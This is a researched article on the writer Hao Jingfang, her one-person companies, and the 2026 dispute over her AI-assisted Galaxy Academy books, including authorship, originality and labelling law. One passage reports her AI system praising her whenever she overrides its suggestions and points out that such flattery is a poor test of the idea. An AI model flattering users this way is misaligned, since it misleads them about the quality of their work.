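Hao believes that every industry will survive AI but that people will work in entirely new ways. She told Li that everyone must be able to operate independently rather than just carry out tasks. As her own staffing shows, a company that can hand most tasks to software or contractors has little reason to keep employees who only follow instructions. Some people who once held such jobs may find work with partner firms, but they would bear more of the risk when orders fall.

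Independence is also much easier for some people than for others. Hao started her Shenzhen companies with a doctorate, a Hugo Award, a catalogue of stories to adapt and nine years in business. Hubei Daily (2026) argued in June that One Person Companies create new kinds of work but demand a high level of ability, that the opportunities are very uneven, and that founders can't hand everything to AI and get rich without working. It cited research by China's market regulator, which found that most founders were born after 1990 and that the companies were concentrated in three large coastal regions and the new industrial cities of central and western China.

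Hao's education work partly addresses this, since a child who learns to find and solve problems is better prepared to work alone, but it can't help adults who have already lost their jobs. Her 2018 proposal to spend the extra profits from AI on displaced workers makes more sense in a world of three-person businesses than demanding that everyone become independent.

### Her work in late 2026

Hao now mainly writes and runs her companies. She told Yangcheng Evening News that she sets aside two or three weeks at a time to write, then returns to other work. She intended to continue *Galaxy Academy* for as long as children liked it, and to turn her latest adult novel into a series. She was also considering training courses in creative writing with AI. Shortly before the interview, she had helped children finish a story with an AI system at a book event in Guangzhou.

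Her other roles are less certain. Li doesn't name the four companies. Tongxing Academy is probably one of them, but it may no longer sell the courses it offered in 2020. She no longer works at the CDRF, and the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* was already describing her work there in the past tense in June 2025.

Hao eventually wants to write a realist novel about the founders, investors and parents she has met during about ten years in business. She expects it to be among the hardest things to write because it would have to stay entirely within present-day reality.

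## Writing with AI and the 2026 dispute over Galaxy Academy

Hao wrote about AI for years before she used it to write. Her 2017 story collection 人之彼岸 (*Mirror of Man*) includes "Qiankun and Alex", about a global AI that learns by watching a child. Another 2017 story, "Where Are You?", is about an artificial double.

By 2025 she was arguing that AI couldn't replace writers. Sixth Tone's *Famed Chinese Sci-Fi Writer Sparks Debate Over AI-Written Books* quotes an article she wrote that year, which describes AI as "data-driven" and prone to "conformity". She wrote that only "sincere and committed creators" could develop a truly distinctive style. She later said that AI could score 90 in any field but couldn't replace the people who score 99.

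Hao has said little in public about the larger dangers of AI, such as people losing control of it, or about how governments should regulate the companies that develop it. Her policy proposals mostly concern jobs and schooling. She told Chao News in August 2026 that she did not fear AI replacing her as a writer, because writing depends so heavily on the writer's intent.

### The June interview

On 3 June 2026 an account on the messaging service WeChat published an interview with Hao under a headline saying that half of her fiction was now created with AI. When asked whether she used AI, Hao said that its share of the writing in *Galaxy Academy* could already reach half. She added that her publisher's editors kept praising how well she had written that year, and that readers couldn't tell which parts came from AI.

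ITHome, a technology news site, traces the remarks to a report by the local media service of Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Hao had joined a community of One Person Companies. ITHome dates the report to 5 June, so the service may have republished the interview from two days earlier. By 15 June ITHome could no longer find the report, and why it disappeared is unclear.

The remark concerned only part of the series. According to Sixth Tone, Hao had used an AI system trained on her earlier work to help write the last two of the five books. If AI had written half the text of those two and none of the others, it would have written about a fifth of the series.

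The story reached the list of most-searched topics on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, on 14 June. One user was disappointed in Hao, and another found it strange that a writer would be proud that readers hadn't noticed AI gradually replacing her. Others welcomed her openness. One of them thought it was better than hiding her use of AI and called on all writers to disclose theirs.

According to the news magazine Vista, readers had already begun to search new books for signs of AI, such as strained metaphors and repeated "not this but that" sentences. One reader counted ten such sentences in two pages. Many claimed that AI had written a university professor's book on fan culture, although its first author said her team had spent five years on fieldwork and used no AI. Such claims were usually impossible to prove or disprove. Hao, a well-known author, had now confirmed that she used AI,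 and said that nobody had noticed.

### How she makes the books

Hao replied on 16 June in an interview with China News Weekly. She said she had meant that AI contributed about 50% of the work of creating a story, and that the earlier short interview had led people to think it wrote 50% of the text. She divides the work into ten stages of three steps each. The first nine cover the central idea and synopsis, the main character, the central conflict, the fictional world, the other characters, the main character's actions, everyone else's actions and relationships, the scene-by-scene outline, and the revision of that outline. The tenth is writing and revising the story itself.

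Hao uses AI throughout her writing process. It suggests objects for the characters to use and finds material on scientific principles that she doesn't fully understand. When she runs short of plot ideas, she asks it for ten or twenty and chooses among them. She also has it propose outlines, which she reworks repeatedly. In the final stage, it writes "reference passages" in her earlier style, and she uses these as drafts.

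Hao built the system herself, except for the underlying language model, and had posted about it on Weibo in March. It draws on a collection of her works and characters, so its suggestions can fit her stories and its drafts can resemble her prose. When she demonstrated it to Chao News, she said she had also asked a Stanford physics professor to check whether the world of *Galaxy Academy* made sense.

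This arrangement deals with only part of the problem she described in 2025. A system based on her books may produce less generic prose than an ordinary chatbot, but it could also make her new books more like her old ones. Hao believes it has instead let her try genres and points of view she used to avoid.

She also enjoys the AI's company, which she contrasted with the period of her collection 孤独深处 (roughly "Deep in Solitude"), when she had nobody to discuss her ideas with. When she rejects a suggestion, the AI sometimes replies that her own idea has made the story better, which she finds heartwarming. Such praise is a poor test of the idea, because a chatbot may well praise a weak one too.

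### Three meanings of "half"

"Half" could refer to the text, the work or the time, and Hao's figures give a different answer for each.

She has given no figure for AI's share of the text since June, and it can't be worked out from her figure for AI's share of the work. The tenth stage, which produces the text, is only three of the thirty steps. If all the steps count equally and AI does half the work overall, it could write none of the text and do about 56% of everything else, or write all of the text and do about 44% of everything else. A novelist abroad was more precise in 2024, saying that about 5% of a novel came word for word from ChatGPT, according to a commentary by Guangming Online.

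The 50% is also a rough estimate, since the steps differ greatly in length and difficulty. Choosing the central idea may take a minute but matter more than a week of research.

A volume of *Galaxy Academy* has about 50,000 to 60,000 Chinese characters. Hao told Yangcheng Evening News that a book of this length used to take her more than two months and now takes about three weeks with AI. Designing an object for a story could once take a day, and working out what Charles Darwin and his shipmates ate, wore and sailed in took two days. Now AI gathers the material and writes a first draft, and she checks the facts.

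### Did she write every line?

Hao told China News Weekly that "every line was ultimately written by me". The word "ultimately" matters because, by her own account, AI drafted some passages first. In October she said that she picks out the usable parts of such drafts and connects the literary parts herself. She also said that she types all the scenes with dialogue, which suggests that she doesn't write everything else from scratch.

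Her favourite comparison has the same problem. She compared AI to a vegetable seller who provides a whole market while the writer decides what to cook, but she added that the seller also helps with the frying.

The pace of Hao's work doesn't settle the dispute. Writing a book in three weeks takes 2,400 to 2,900 characters a day, which a practised writer could manage. But Hao said the literary part took only about 20% of her time, and plot, objects and other details took the rest. If that applies to the three weeks and includes all the writing, she writes 12,000 to 14,000 characters a day for about four days, which would be hard without relying heavily on drafts. If it describes her old routine, she wrote 4,000 to 5,000 characters a day, a much more ordinary pace.

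Her claim is therefore most convincing if it means that she approved every line and rewrote many of them, but doubtful if it means that she composed them all. Saved drafts and prompts could show how much she changed.

Yu Long (余龙), an intellectual property lawyer, told Cover News that authors should keep such records. He said the difference between assistance and ghostwriting depends on who makes the substantial creative decisions. AI can prepare a first draft and still count as an assistant if a person chooses the subject, structure and wording and approves the final text. Hao's method probably passes this test, although plot ideas are a larger contribution than the research, polishing and drafting that Yu gave as examples.

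### Originality and human feeling

Some critics accused Hao of betraying originality. Yangcheng Evening News put it to her that even if she gave the system only her own writing, the underlying model had learned from other people's. Hao replied that she too had read Hemingway, Dumas, *Jane Eyre* and *Dream of the Red Chamber* before writing new books. She thought it was a double standard to accept a book as original when its author had read a thousand others, but to reject one written by an AI that had read ten thousand. In her view, a work's originality depends on how closely it resembles existing ones.

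That is a reasonable test for plagiarism, but it doesn't show who wrote the book. A machine could produce a story unlike any other without a person contributing much to it. Yu said that Chinese copyright law protects the product of human intellectual work, so text from a machine alone gets no protection however good it is. The law sets no minimum percentage of human writing.

Hao's stronger answer is that she supplies the judgement. Dai Wei (戴薇), who teaches literature at Jinan University, found some support for this in her classes. Students using the same model produced very different texts because they asked different questions, chose different results and revised them differently. Dai suggested that writing might become more about choosing than about working out every word.

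The novelist Su Jianqi (苏见祈) tried letting AI write for him, then changed 84% of the result. He told Cover News that he would find it hard to accept a reader's praise for AI-written text, because the praise would belong to the AI. Hao had been pleased by her editors' praise, which makes sense if she regards the choices as the achievement.

Readers also feared that AI would take the humanity out of books. Hao asked in reply who could make you lose your humanity if you didn't throw it away yourself. This makes the writer responsible but doesn't explain how feeling gets into the prose. Her account of dialogue is more helpful. She found that the AI tools she was using in 2026 made characters say exactly what they wanted. In a negotiation, people hide their limits and test each other's intentions, but the AI went straight to threats and bribes. Two people in a quarrel may both want to make up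 and still say hurtful things, so she wrote those scenes herself.

These are one writer's impressions of particular tools, and newer models may do better. She also seems to write the most personal parts of a story herself, although feeling can matter just as much in description or in deciding what happens next.

### Other writers and unequal advantages

Mo Yan, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2012, accepted AI as a tool but said that ambitious writers should not surrender to it and should keep pursuing original work. Hao would probably agree, though they may differ on how much a writer can hand over to AI before it counts as surrender.

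The science fiction writer Chen Qiufan (陈楸帆) has used AI in his work since 2017 and was among the first Chinese authors to say so. He described his attitude as "between embracing it and remaining vigilant". He argued in a 2025 paper on science fiction in the AI era that literary institutions needed to change to deal with copyright, ethics and authorship.

Many other writers use AI without saying so. Liu Yuanju (刘远举), in a comment for Southern Metropolis Daily, thought that Hao could be open about it because science fiction readers care most about ideas and plot, and that an admission would do more damage to a famous writer whose readers value style. Liu's explanation fits Hao's defence, in which she emphasised that the central ideas were hers. But Liu underestimated how much Hao's readers minded.

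Hao also hopes that AI will let more people write. She has met many who have stories and feelings but can't get them onto the page, and she said that writing should not be the privilege of a small group. Zhao Wenyuan (赵文元) was less sure that everyone would benefit equally. In an essay for Huxiu, a business and technology site, he did not object to Hao's use of AI and thought readers should judge the books by their quality, but he worried that people with money could use better AI than everyone else. A famous writer also gets better placement in shops, wider distribution and endorsements from other well-known people, so an equally good book written with AI by an unknown author might not sell as well.

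Both could be right. AI can help a person who struggles with writing to finish a first book, while an established author with a good system produces a book every three weeks. More people could then write, but they would face more competition for readers.

Zhao's last question was whether people who profit from AI would also take responsibility for its results. Yu likewise advises that an author may be legally liable, even without intending to copy, if an AI-assisted book closely resembles an earlier one the author could have had access to. Hao insists that every line is ultimately hers, which gives her the credit for the text and would also make it hard for her to blame the software for a mistake.

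### Whether readers should be told

Before June, the published books contained no mention of the AI. China News Weekly asked Hao whether this had damaged readers' trust. She said her editor could add a note that AI had taken part in the writing, as long as it didn't call the book an AI creation. She hadn't added one earlier because no law required authors to state what percentage AI had written. Her Weibo post in March shows that she wasn't keeping the system secret, but a parent buying the book in a shop was unlikely to have seen the post.

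Bi Ge (毕舸), a commentator for Shangyou News, thought the real problem was that readers learned only afterwards that Hao had used AI. Hao had compared herself to a comic artist whose assistants do the shading and colouring. Bi replied that ideas and expression are inseparable in literature, so an AI that helps with the fictional world, the characters' relationships and several drafts inevitably shapes the finished book. Hao's comparison does understate the AI's role, since the AI also suggests what happens in the story.

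Bi also disputed her account of the law. China's labelling measures for AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, before the two disputed books came out, and Bi said the measures require creators to label such text. But he conceded that the rules are vague when AI helps with planning but a person writes the words.

Two lawyers read the measures more narrowly. Yu said they mainly concern internet services. Providers of AI tools must attach visible and hidden labels to what the tools generate, and platforms that distribute the content must check for these labels and alert users. Gao Cheng (高成), who leads the AI practice at a Beijing law firm, told Vista that the measures cover AI platforms, distribution platforms, app stores and users. Neither lawyer knew of a specific rule requiring labels in printed books, so Hao was probably right that hers did not need them. The measures might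 still apply to an excerpt posted online.

Both lawyers still recommended telling readers about the use of AI. Gao said that a publisher could mislead consumers, perhaps fraudulently, if it advertised a wholly AI-generated book as the product of years of an author's work. *Galaxy Academy* is far from that extreme. Gao suggested a note describing what AI had done, such as assisting with the writing or polishing the language. Hao had asked in June whether a book with 1% AI involvement should carry the same label as one with 50%. Gao's note would also answer that question, since a description of the tasks would give readers more information than either percentage.

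Sixth Tone reported in June that Hao would label future books as "created with AI assistance". In August she told Chao News she wanted to hold a writing contest in which entrants couldn't say whether they had used AI until the judges chose the winners. In October she said that labels were fine but made little difference, because audiences watched AI-made comic dramas even when platforms labelled them. She hadn't withdrawn her offer to label her books, but she no longer seemed to think that readers needed the information. The training courses she was considering also gave her a commercial interest in making AI-assisted writing seem normal.

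The same month she proposed what she called a "Turing test", after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Readers would choose the better works without knowing which involved AI. She thought publishers should not prefer a weak book written without AI to a better one made with it.

Such a test could show whether readers enjoy AI-assisted stories as much as others, but each author would have to write some stories with AI and some without. Otherwise, the AI-assisted stories might do well only because better writers wrote them. Hao already has one informal result. A mother told her child that AI had helped with *Galaxy Academy*, and the child asked what was wrong with that, then reread the book and couldn't identify the AI's contribution. Some parents might still want to know about the AI's role before they buy the book, even if their children enjoy it.
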